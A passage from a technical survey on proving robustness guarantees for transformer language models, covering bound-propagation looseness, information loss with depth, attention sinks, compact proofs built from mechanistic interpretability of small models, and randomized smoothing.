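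For changes up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times the predicted sum. CROWN also tended to be looser where the predicted looseness was greater, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.90 over all 132 cases. Ataei stated the predictions before running the computation, so the agreement is good evidence that bounding the operations separately causes most of the looseness in these remainders.

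For very small changes, the linear part dominates and linear bounds are exact for it, so these factors don't mean that a bound on the whole block is 140 times too large. But the remainder grows with the square of the change, so it dominates for larger changes. In a deep network, the excess in each block's bound also carries over into the next block's bound.

If a coupled method for whole blocks removed a factor of 140 from the remainder, the input could move about 12 times as far ($\sqrt{140}$) before the bound on the remainder reached its old size. A limit of 0.1% would become 1.2%. This is a large gain, but in the earlier one-layer example, the bound left the second layer's input uncertain by about 20% of its length. The gain would therefore probably not be enough by itself to prove overwhelming with a prompt of a few hundred tokens. This is a rough extrapolation, because the remainder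 stops being quadratic at larger changes.

### Could the coupled method scale?

The moment matrix grows quickly with the number of moving tokens. Each head of GPT-2 small reads a token through only 192 dimensions, and Ataei proves that the others can be dropped without loss, but the matrix still has 966 rows for five moving tokens. The median solve time grows roughly cubically, from 22 seconds for five tokens to 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen.

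In the running example of a proof of overwhelming, 26 of the 425 positions vary at the second layer. The other 399 would each add only one row to the matrix, for their attention weight. If the cubic growth continued, one head would take about an hour, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A matrix for a complete block would also need to include layer normalization and the 3,072 units of the feed-forward network at each position.

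A sparser version replaces the large matrix with one small matrix for each token, containing only the query, that token and its weight. Each small matrix has at most 386 rows, so the problem grows linearly with the number of tokens. The proof of second-order accuracy still applies because it never uses the omitted products, but Ataei hasn't measured how much accuracy the sparser version loses in practice.

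Another option is to train models that are easier to certify. Ataei gives an explicit formula for a constant that bounds a head's second-order gap. The constant increases with the size of the query–key matrix, the length of the tokens and the spread of the values. It is differentiable almost everywhere, so a training procedure could penalize it. No one has tested this yet. The penalty would favour heads whose attention changes slowly, and the earlier experiments with norm caps suggest that this may make a language model considerably less accurate.

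The digit classifiers of Salman and colleagues show the trade-off. Training against the relaxation for changes of 0.1 per pixel brought the certified error within 3 percentage points of the exact error, but the error on unchanged images was 4.1%, compared with 2.1% after ordinary training. For changes of 0.3, the certified and exact errors were almost equal, at 60.2% and 59.9%, but the network misclassified 39% of the unchanged images.

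## Does the loss of information in deep transformers make them easier to certify?

Every added layer has so far made the certified bounds looser, but depth may also help. Each attention layer averages vectors, so after many layers a single token may have little influence on the prediction. This is the over-squashing mentioned earlier, a term from work on graph neural networks. If the free tokens lose most of their influence, it might be easier to prove that they don't matter.

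### Influence as a sum over paths

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, bound how strongly the final vector at the last position responds to a small change in one input token. At each layer, information from the token either stays at its position, through the residual stream, or moves to a later position, through attention. A path from token $i$ to the last position $n$ is a sequence of such steps. In slightly simplified notation, the bound adds up the weights of all paths:

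$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar a^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

Each factor $\bar a_{jk}$ is the attention weight from position $j$ to position $k$, divided by a constant for layer normalization, plus 1 if $j = k$. Early tokens have many paths to the last position, while the last token has only one. Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a limiting case, the bound goes to zero for every token except the first as the number of layers grows. This looks ideal for proving overwhelming, because the first token belongs to the fixed string.

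The example text has three tokens, one fixed, one free and one query. Every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The table uses the constants from the limiting case.

| Layers | Fixed token's share | Free token's share | Query token's share | Free token's bound without the final division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% | 3.8 |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 0.8% | 804,000 |

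The free token's share is small after 12 layers, but the total grows by a factor of 4 per layer. A certificate depends on the absolute change in the logits, so a falling share doesn't help if the total rises faster. The limiting case cancels the total's growth by assuming that the final layer normalization divides by $4^L$. For 12 layers, the coordinates of the residual stream would therefore need a standard deviation of about 17 million. The last column leaves this division out.

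The formula also treats the attention weights as independent of the input. In the earlier example of a head that reads the numbers 0, 10 and −10, the path formula counts only the attention weight of 1/3, although the output moves 67 times as fast as the token at 0. So the formula isn't a sound bound for a real model. Barbero and colleagues point out that one could differentiate the attention weights too. That would bring back the terms that made the Lipschitz constants of attention so large.

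### Texts that become hard to tell apart

The same paper also proves *representational collapse*. If two texts are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more, their final vectors at the last position become arbitrarily close as the texts grow. The proof goes layer by layer. One extra token hardly changes the attention weights in a long text, so the last positions of the two texts receive almost the same average, and their vectors enter the next layer almost equal.

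In terms of overwhelming, the theorem covers two choices of free text, the empty string and a single copy of the query token. It doesn't cover any other free token, and it doesn't give a length at which a particular model's outputs agree.

The theorem also assumes that the effect of position fades with distance. Stambler and colleagues describe the result as one for models without position encoding, but the theorem allows more than that. A counterexample in the appendix shows that some such assumption is necessary. If the scores are 1, 0, 1, 0, … for one text and 0, 1, 0, 1, … for the other, the attention weights differ by a total of 0.92 out of a possible 2, at any length. The effect of rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys, doesn't fade in this way, so they don't strictly satisfy the assumption.

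Gemma 7B's representations converge even though it uses rotary encodings. When Barbero and colleagues asked it to count the ones in a string of ones, the final vectors for $n$ and $n+1$ ones differed by little more than the rounding error at a length of around 50. The difference shrank more slowly with random digits. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Gemini 1.5 made a related mistake when asked for the last element of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 elements, but did much better when the zero came first.

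Barbero and colleagues conclude that a model that uses low-precision numbers cannot respond differently to such pairs. This is probably right in most cases, but closeness alone doesn't prove it. Two numbers that differ by a millionth round to different values if a rounding boundary lies between them, so a certificate would need the usual comparison with the logit margin.

### Similar tokens in one text

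Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, study a different collapse. They prove that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at all positions of a text approach one common vector doubly exponentially with depth. Their distance from it might go from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001 and $10^{-8}$. This is usually called *rank collapse*, although the rank can formally stay full at any positive distance.

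Residual connections counteract this loss of information. If attention gives two positions the same average $a$, their new vectors are $x_1 + a$ and $x_2 + a$, which are as far apart as $x_1$ and $x_2$ were. The feed-forward network can then push them further apart. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that rank collapse really occurs only in linear systems.

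Even after complete rank collapse, the output can still depend on the free text. Suppose every position attends equally to all $n$ positions, with no mask and no residual stream. After one layer, every position holds the average of the input vectors, so the collapse is complete. If a free token's vector moves by 1, this average moves by $1/n$, and it still moves by $1/n$ after a hundred more layers. Rank collapse means that different positions in the same text have similar vectors, but to certify the model we need to compare the same position across two texts.

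### How much can one token change?

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that replacing one token other than the last in a text of $n$ tokens changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. This holds for any fixed number of layers in a model without layer normalization. If no attention score exceeds $A$ in absolute value, no token can receive more than about $e^{2A}/n$ of the attention, so each layer passes only a small part of the change to other positions.

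Hahn's proof gives the constant as $H^L C^{2L} D$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $D$ is the distance between the two tokens' vectors, and

$$C = 2\,(1 + e^{2A} + \mathrm{Lip}(\mathrm{FFN})) .$$

With one head and $A$, $D$ and the Lipschitz constant all equal to 1, the bound drops below 1 at about 124,000 tokens for two layers and about $4\times10^{30}$ tokens for 12 layers. The constants in the bound should be even larger, because the printed proof omits the change in the attention weights. That change is also of order $1/n$, so the rate is correct and a repaired proof would only need a larger constant.

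Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, state an explicit bound for prompts made of worked examples. If one example changes in a prompt with $N$ positions, the output of a $D$-layer model changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{N}\big((1+\Gamma)\,e^{\Gamma}\big)^D .$$

The layers have no residual stream or normalization. The token vectors have length at most about 1 and the query–key matrix has norm at most $\Gamma/2$, so attention scores lie roughly between $-\Gamma/2$ and $\Gamma/2$. The table evaluates the bound at 425 positions, the length of the running example.

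| Layers | $\Gamma = 0.1$ | $\Gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 0.049 | 3.1 million |

These layers can't lengthen vectors, so 4.1 is already vacuous. Li and colleagues consider the exponential dependence on depth tolerable because models such as GPT-2 and BERT have only 12 to 48 layers. That seems too optimistic unless $\Gamma$ is very small, in which case attention is nearly uniform. The measurements of Castin and colleagues on GPT-2 and BERT would correspond to a $\Gamma$ of at least 200, which gives a factor of about $10^{89}$ per layer.

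Trained models also don't behave as the $1/n$ rate suggests. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that transformers easily learn to output the first bit of a string, although at this rate the bit's influence should shrink as the string grows. A model can avoid this if its attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length, or if layer normalization magnifies the small differences.

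They prove more refined bounds for models with layer normalization, but the constants are enormous. One factor is the exponential of $4d$ times a sum of query–key norms over all layers after the first. For width $d = 768$, two layers and a query–key norm of 1, that factor is about $10^{1334}$.

Some of Hahn and Rofin's bounds also cover only most inputs, or the average input. These bounds use *average sensitivity*, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings. Parity has the maximum, $n$. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer is this sensitive on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights change its outputs substantially. Training is therefore unlikely to find such a model, so there is good reason to expect that most single changes to the input don't affect a trained transformer's output.

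A function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive on some inputs. For the majority function on 101 bits, an average of about 8 of the 101 possible flips change the answer. But if the string has 51 ones and 50 zeros, flipping any of the 51 ones changes it. Someone trying to find a free text that breaks a certificate would look for strings like that one.

### Fixing tokens to capture attention

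Another theorem of Hahn's shows a more severe loss of information in transformers with *hard attention*, where each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such model and any fraction above zero, say 10%, one can fix that fraction of the bits in a sufficiently long binary input so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ doesn't grow with the input's length. The fixed bits are chosen to attract the heads' attention. The proof removes one layer at a time. Once each first-layer head can read only a few positions, each first-layer output is a function of only a few input bits, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

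So depth is no obstacle here in principle, but the constant grows extremely fast. If each vector entering a layer depends on at most $c$ input bits, each vector leaving it depends on at most $c\,(2^c kH + 1)$, where $k$ is a number that the proof needs to be large. Even with $k = H = 1$, this bound grows from 1 to 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion after three layers. The proof also shows only that a suitable choice of fixed bits exists, and it doesn't cover the softmax attention that real models use.

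### Attention sinks

Trained language models do have a mechanism that limits how far a change spreads. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. The value vector of such a token, called an *attention sink*, tends to be short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that models learn sinks to avoid mixing tokens too much.

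In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the model with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. Attention sinks were almost absent in small models trained on texts of 128 tokens and became common when the training texts were longer. When one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B was changed, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much less through the model with the start marker in place than without it.

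A sink in the fixed string is very useful for a certificate. With a causal mask, its key and value are constant at every layer, and it draws attention away from the free tokens without making the prompt longer. In the earlier example with 25 free tokens among 425 positions, if the first token's score is high enough to get 80% of the attention and all the other scores are equal, the free tokens' share falls from 6% to 1.2%. If every score is known only to within ±1, their largest possible share is 8% with the sink and 32% without it. At ±2, the figures are 39% and 77%. The sink improves the bound, but it only delays the exponential growth.

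The percentages for Llama are averages over ordinary prompts, and the worst case may be quite different. For example, one first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends to the start marker by default but switches sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. The head does nothing on most texts, but free text can contain apostrophes. A proof would need an upper bound on the free tokens' scores in every head, for every free text, and this bound will be high for heads that respond to a specific trigger. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sinks in GPT-2 to one circuit. If a program could bound that circuit's output, it might get a lower bound on the sink's scores with little computation.

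Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues also extend the path formula to several heads and use it to predict that larger models will have stronger sinks. They again leave out the derivative of the softmax, so the formula explains the trend but can't be used to certify a model.

### What would a computable version need?

To turn any of these results into a certificate, a program would have to compute every constant from the trained weights at the text's actual length. It would have to include the change in the attention weights and replace the assumed layer normalization constants with a proven lower limit on the variance of the vectors that free text can produce. The bound would have to hold for every free string and be smaller than half the top token's lead.

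The recursion for the query token in the section on the second layer already has this form. The results on information loss suggest tightening it by allowing for blocks that shrink the deviation and by using a separate lower bound on the attention that the sink receives in each head. An easy first test would be to search for free texts that draw attention away from the sinks in a model with two or three layers. If the search finds texts that take most of the attention in many heads, sinks won't help much. If it finds none, a bound on the sinks' scores would be worth trying to prove.

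### Limits on a whole architecture

Another group of theorems shows that no transformer of a given size can do a certain task. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, proves that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions if their domain is large compared with the layer. For example, the layer might be given a list of every pupil's teacher and every teacher's birthplace, and have to work out where Ana's teacher was born.

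As in the one-layer proof of overwhelming, the query is constant, so each token adds its own term to the numerator and denominator of the weighted average. Two people who each hold one of the lists could therefore compute their parts separately and exchange only a few numbers. If the lists are long enough, these numbers can't carry all the information that computing the answer might require.

This argument fails with a second layer, because the keys and values in the second list may already depend on the first. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), by Chen, Peng and Wu, handles this with a communication game that has one round per layer. After each round, the proof keeps only a large set of inputs that have produced the same messages so far. If the final set contains inputs with different correct answers, the model must get some of them wrong. The hard task for an $L$-layer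 model is to compose a sequence of $L$ functions.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a stronger limit for an idealized class of transformers. For a text of $2N$ tokens, a message of about $C \log N$ bits describing the first half is enough to compute every vector in the second half, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. Such a model therefore can't check whether two long halves are identical.

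These theorems show that every model in a class, whatever its weights, fails on some input. They don't show that a particular model gives the same output on all inputs in a set. They also apply only when the input contains more information than the model can pass on. Twenty-five free tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry about 372 bits, while a single vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. So no counting argument of this kind can show that a model the size of GPT-2 ignores 25 tokens, and a proof of that has to use the trained weights.

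## Can an understanding of the model's mechanism shorten the proof?

Every method so far treats the weights of a trained model as given numbers and ignores what they do. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* have worked out what the weights do in some small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used these results to write *compact proofs*, which establish a bound on a model's performance with much less computation than running the model on every input.

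The guarantee concerns average accuracy. For inputs $t$ from a distribution $D$, it reads

$$\Pr_{t \sim D}\big[\text{the model's answer on } t \text{ is correct}\big] \ge b .$$

As with the other certificates, a general theorem covers the program, and the program then computes $b$ for a particular model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short, vacuous proof, and one that runs the model on every input gives an exact but very long one. (The proofs treat computer arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors to later work.)

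### Finding the largest of four integers

In the test task, Max-of-K, the model reads $K$ integers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. In the main experiments $K$ is 4, which gives $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible sequences. The models have one layer with a single attention head, a width of 32, and no feed-forward network or layer normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights. On average, the models get 99.92% of all sequences right.

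The models all solve the task in much the same way. The head pays more attention to larger integers. Raising an integer by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest integer usually gets the highest logit. The order of the integers has little effect.

### From 16.8 million sequences to five tables

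The proof splits the head into two parts. The *query-key* part determines how much attention each position gets, and the *output-value* part determines what attending to a position does to the logits. If $x_i$ is the integer at position $i$ and $q$ is the last integer, the logit for answer $k$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(V_{x_i,k} + V'_{i,k}\big) + D_{q,k}, \qquad a_i \propto e^{\,S_{q,x_i} + S'_{q,i}} .$$

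The tables $S$ and $S'$ give the attention scores, $V$ and $V'$ give the effects on the logits, and $D$ is the last integer's direct contribution through the residual stream. Together they contain 12,800 numbers, which determine the model's answer on every sequence.

The split also reduces the number of sequences to check. Fix the last integer, the largest integer $m$ and a wrong answer $k$, and let $u_x = V_{x,k} - V_{x,m}$ be the amount by which attending to $x$ favours the wrong answer. Suppose two of the other positions hold different integers $x$ and $y$, both smaller than $m$. If the weighted average of the $u$ values is $\lambda$, then

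$$\sum_i e^{s_i}\,(u_{x_i} - \lambda) = 0 ,$$

where $s_i$ is the score at position $i$. If $e^{S_{q,x}}(u_x - \lambda)$ is at least as large as the same expression for $y$, replacing $y$ with $x$ cannot lower the sum, so the average stays at $\lambda$ or rises. Otherwise, replacing $x$ with $y$ has this effect. One of the two replacements therefore always gives a sequence that is at least as bad. (Position only multiplies each term by a positive factor, and the program bounds $V'$ separately.) The same rearrangement made a single head with a constant query easy to solve exactly.

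So the program only has to check sequences in which the smaller integers before the last position are all equal. To prove that the model answers 50 on the sequence 50, 31, 7, 20, the program only needs to check 50, 31, 31, 20 and 50, 7, 7, 20, with the first three integers in any order. If 48 of the 50 integers below 50 pass this check, the model is right on at least $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ of the 7,500 sequences that end in 20 and contain one 50 and two smaller integers before it. Over all choices of the largest and last integers, the program checks about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences.

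This proof certifies 95.3% accuracy on average. It takes about 34 million operations, while running the model on every sequence takes about 140 trillion. The saving is even greater for longer sequences. For $K = 20$, exhaustive checking would take about $2^{70}$ times as much compute as training GPT-3, but the compact proof certifies 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

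To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues use the fact that the head attends more to larger integers. An integer four below the maximum gets less than 1% as much attention as the maximum, so its exact value makes little difference. The program can therefore group all integers below some threshold and assume the worst about them, which reduces the cases to about 6,000. It counts a sequence as an error if another integer is too close to the maximum, which in one model happens in about 6.9% of all sequences.

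Grouping forces the program to bound some terms separately even though they depend on the same integer. For example, let one term be $y$ and the other $-y + z$, with $y$ between 0 and 10 and $z$ between 0 and 1. Their sum is $z$, whose minimum is 0, but adding their separate minimums gives $-10$. The program can recover most of this loss by moving the second term's average over $z$, which is $-y + 0.5$, into the first term before taking the minimums. This makes the bound exact in this example. In the Max-of-4 proofs, this correction doubles the certified accuracy.

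| Proof for $K=4$ | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 99.9% |
| Tables and repeated integers | $3.4\times10^{7}$ | 95.3% |
| Smaller integers grouped, without the correction | $2.1\times10^{6}$ | 34.9% |
| Smaller integers grouped, with the correction | $2.1\times10^{6}$ | 70.2% |
| Grouped, with approximate attention scores | $4.2\times10^{6}$ | 67.5% |
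| Grouped, with the crudest bounds on scores and direct path | $2.1\times10^{6}$ | 28.3% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two. A model that repeated the last integer would be right 26% of the time, so a bound of 28.3% proves very little about the head.

The last two proofs are no shorter than the one that certifies 70.2%. They reduce the work for the attention scores and the direct path, but the program still has to multiply out the whole table $V$, which takes most of the computation. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid that multiplication, which they attribute to lacking a detailed explanation of how the head copies integers through only 32 dimensions.

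Across all 102 proof strategies, those that use more of the explanation are shorter but prove weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation tends to give a better bound. The approximate proofs assume that the scores follow a single pattern, and their bounds are better for models in which that pattern accounts for more of the score table. This relationship is loose, however, and explains 41% of the variation in bounds between models in the strategy where the trend is clearest.

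### Errors that look like noise

The table of attention scores is the product of the query-side embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embeddings. A singular value measures how strongly one pattern contributes to a matrix. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the table's largest singular value is about 7,440 and the next is 15, so nearly the whole table is the single pattern "larger integers score higher". A proof can compute this pattern exactly and bound the rest, and it stays short as long as it doesn't multiply out the full matrices.

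The rest is harmless but difficult to bound. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues were left with four matrices that look like noise. The table below gives several bounds on how much the product of these four matrices can change the difference between two scores. The last column converts each bound into integers, given that the score increases by about 1.2 per integer.

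| How the program bounds the remaining error | Bound on the score difference | Equivalent in integers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two, then bound the product | 1.4 | about 1 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four | 7.6 | 6 |
| Bound one matrix after another, entry by entry | 17 | 14 |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 483 | about 400 |

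With an error bound of 14 integers, the program can no longer prove that the head prefers 50 to 37, though the real error is only about a third of an integer. Like products of Lipschitz constants, the bounds are loose because they allow for the case where all the noisy matrices stretch the same direction most, which rarely happens.

The remaining matrices can't safely be treated as random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the matrices' entries with random ones, the largest difference averaged about 0.23. The real value is 0.33, about four standard deviations higher. An estimate based on randomness would have been too low, because the matrices still contained some structure that the explanation had missed.

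For a model this small, a program can get around the problem by multiplying the matrices. This is feasible even at the size of GPT-2, where one head's table for all pairs of tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. Gross and colleagues avoid the multiplication because they want the length of the proof to measure how well they understand the model. Someone who only wants a certificate has no reason to avoid the multiplication.

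### What a second layer adds

In a model with two attention layers, the query and the key of a second-layer head can each pass through a value and an output matrix in the first layer. The product used to compute an attention score then has up to eight matrices instead of four. With four matrices, multiplying stretching factors overestimated the error by a factor of 23. If each further multiplication increased the overestimate at the same rate, the factor for eight would be about 1,500. This extrapolation is rough, but Gross and colleagues also expect unstructured errors to be a problem across layers, because there may often be no short explanation of why they don't accumulate.

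The number of products grows too. In the one-layer model, information reaches the logits either through the head or directly. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths, even without counting those through feed-forward networks. Multiplying out the matrices along a path is also no longer enough, because the path's contribution depends on the first layer's attention weights, which vary with the input. With layer normalization and feed-forward networks, the program cannot reduce a path to a fixed table at all. The argument for repeated integers fails because changing one token now changes the second layer's input at other positions.

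An *induction head*, which completes repeated patterns, would be a natural first target. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the last token is A, the model predicts B. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so the position of B carries the information that A came before it. A head in the second layer attends to positions that follow an A and copies the token there.

An accurate explanation of the first layer could keep the second layer's bound useful, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the first-layer head gives the previous token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on every input, and that a perfect match gives a second-layer score of 10 and no match gives 0. The score at the right position is then at least $10(1-\varepsilon)$, and the score anywhere else is at most $10\varepsilon$. With 99 other positions, the right one is guaranteed about 97% of the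 attention if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but only about 36% if $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The one-layer methods could bound $\varepsilon$, because the first layer's inputs are known embeddings, but a real proof would also have to include the errors in the matrices.

A single arXiv query for papers since January 2025 found no compact proof that gives a useful bound on the whole of a trained model with two or more attention layers. The search did not cover forums, blogs or news, so such a proof may exist elsewhere. The closest result was *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which constructs two-layer transformers that act as induction heads. The construction lets a parameter grow without limit so that attention to unwanted tokens vanishes, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0$. This proves that suitable weights exist in the limit, but it doesn't certify trained weights.

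### Other explained models

Compact proofs have made more progress with feed-forward networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer models that add two numbers modulo 59. Attention in these models is constant, so the main difficulty is the feed-forward network's 512 units.

Yip and colleagues discovered that the units together approximate an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a frequency $k$, it is

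$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each unit contributes one rectangle under the curve, at an angle $\phi$ that the program can read directly from the weights. To bound the network's error on all inputs, the program bounds how far the rectangles' total area can be from the area under the curve. This gap depends on the rectangles' widths and on how steep the curve is.

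For one frequency in the main model, the angles are 0.054 apart on average. If the spacing were perfectly even, the error of the non-linear part would be at most about a fifth of that part's average size. The actual spacing is uneven, so the certified error must be larger, but Yip and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds, and the time to compute them grows only linearly with the number of weights. In this case the errors have a known structure, and the program can add them up without assuming that each one magnifies the next. The proof covers only the feed-forward network's output, not attention.

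In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition or combining two rearrangements of a list. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

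People have to write all of these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes to automate the process with *crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a second network that learns a list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and uses them to reconstruct the model's internal vectors at many layers. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ bounds the reconstruction error after layer $\ell$ and $K_\ell$ is that layer's Lipschitz constant, then

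$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell ,$$

where $\tau_\ell$ is the error from predicting one layer's features from the previous layer's. This is the same kind of recursion that made Lipschitz bounds explode with depth. For a complete language model with 33 million parameters the bound is vacuous, though the paper reports useful bounds within a single feed-forward layer.

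Part of $\tau_\ell$ comes from features that act on the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total input to a unit on average. An extra penalty in training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. Explanations can thus be trained to be easier to use in proofs, much as interval training makes networks easier to verify. But the reconstructions get worse with depth, preserving over 90% of a feed-forward layer's contribution to performance in the first layer and only 13% in the last.

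AI systems may also take over some of the mathematics. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, by Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol derived most of the theorems in about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean verified them. One theorem states that a single attention layer needs exactly $n$ heads to compute the parity of $n$ bits. The theorems are about what one-layer models can represent with any weights, so they don't prove anything about a particular trained model, but they suggest that writing proofs by hand may not remain the bottleneck for long.

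### Proofs about typical inputs

Some models are right on nearly all inputs but fail on a few strange ones. Suppose a Max-of-20 model is given nineteen 62s and one 63, and its head gives the 63 about 3.4 times as much attention as each 62. The nineteen 62s together then get 85% of the attention, and the model may well answer 62. If it does, no proof can show that the model is right on every input. But such sequences almost never occur at random, and a proof can use their rarity.

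For a fixed largest integer, last integer and wrong answer, the wrong answer can win only if a sum over positions is at least zero. Each term has the form $w_i\,g(x_i)$, where $w_i$ is a positive factor for the position. The function $g(x)$ is the exponentiated score of $x$ multiplied by an upper bound on how much attending to $x$ favours the wrong answer. If the integers are independent, a *Chernoff bound* gives, for any $\lambda > 0$,

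$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i\,g(x_i) \ge 0\Big] \;\le\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda w_i g(x_i)}\big].$$

Each factor on the right is an average over at most 64 integers, so the work grows with the length of the sequence instead of exponentially. The program tries several values of $\lambda$, keeps the best bound, and adds up the bounds for all wrong answers. The other integers are slightly dependent once the largest is known, so the program treats each choice of positions for the largest integer separately.

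Suppose the largest integer contributes $-10$ to the sum, and each of 30 others contributes 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The sum reaches zero only if at least ten of the 30 contribute. The best Chernoff bound on this probability is 0.24%, about five times the exact value of roughly 0.05%, but it would still certify over 99.7% accuracy against this wrong answer.

In exchange, the proof no longer identifies the inputs on which the model is right. The proof with repeated integers does identify them, so adding up the probabilities of the certified sequences gives a bound for other distributions too. A Chernoff bound holds only for the distribution used to calculate it, so, like random sampling, it gives no protection against an attacker. It also requires the tokens to be independent, which they are not in ordinary text. In a second layer, the terms of the sum would depend on each other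 even if the tokens were independent. For a fixed prompt, the method could at best show that nearly all random free strings leave the next token unchanged, which is a weaker property than overwhelming.

### Is a partial explanation enough?

An obvious objection is that nobody can explain a large language model well enough to base a proof on the explanation. Gross and colleagues accept that scaling is an open question. They present compact proofs as a measure of understanding, so a vacuous bound shows where the explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a test of explanations obtained by other methods.

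An incomplete explanation doesn't make a compact proof unsound, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. It can also be very useful, as in the proof that certifies 95.3% on Max-of-4, which uses little more than the split into tables and the fact that position hardly matters. The more detailed explanations shortened the proof but lowered the bound.

This works only if the program has a good bound for the unexplained part. In a one-layer model, it can get one by multiplying matrices and enumerating tokens. In a deep model, it has to fall back on Lipschitz constants or bound propagation, so even a small unexplained part can make the result vacuous. The crosscoder results support the objection for whole-model performance.

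A proof of overwhelming needs a much narrower explanation. It has to show why each head gives the free tokens so little attention that they cannot change the prediction, but not how the model processes text in general. If a short argument about attention sinks could cover most heads, the program could use methods that need more computation on the few that remain.

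## What can be guaranteed about full-size language models?

Methods that track the input through the layers have scaled only as far as GPT-2 small, where they cover only tiny changes to the input. For models with billions of parameters, researchers mostly treat the whole model as a black box. They run it and prove guarantees about a procedure built around it, its answers to one prompt, or how often it fails. The number of layers matters to these proofs only because more layers make each run take more computation.

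### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* replaces a classifier with a vote. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) recounts, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that small changes to the input cannot change the result of such a vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability at least $p > 1/2$, the answer is the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

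$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability $p$, those with a flat boundary between the answers are the most sensitive to a shift of the input. Their boundary is exactly $r$ away. The classifier's weights don't appear anywhere in this argument, so it works at any depth.

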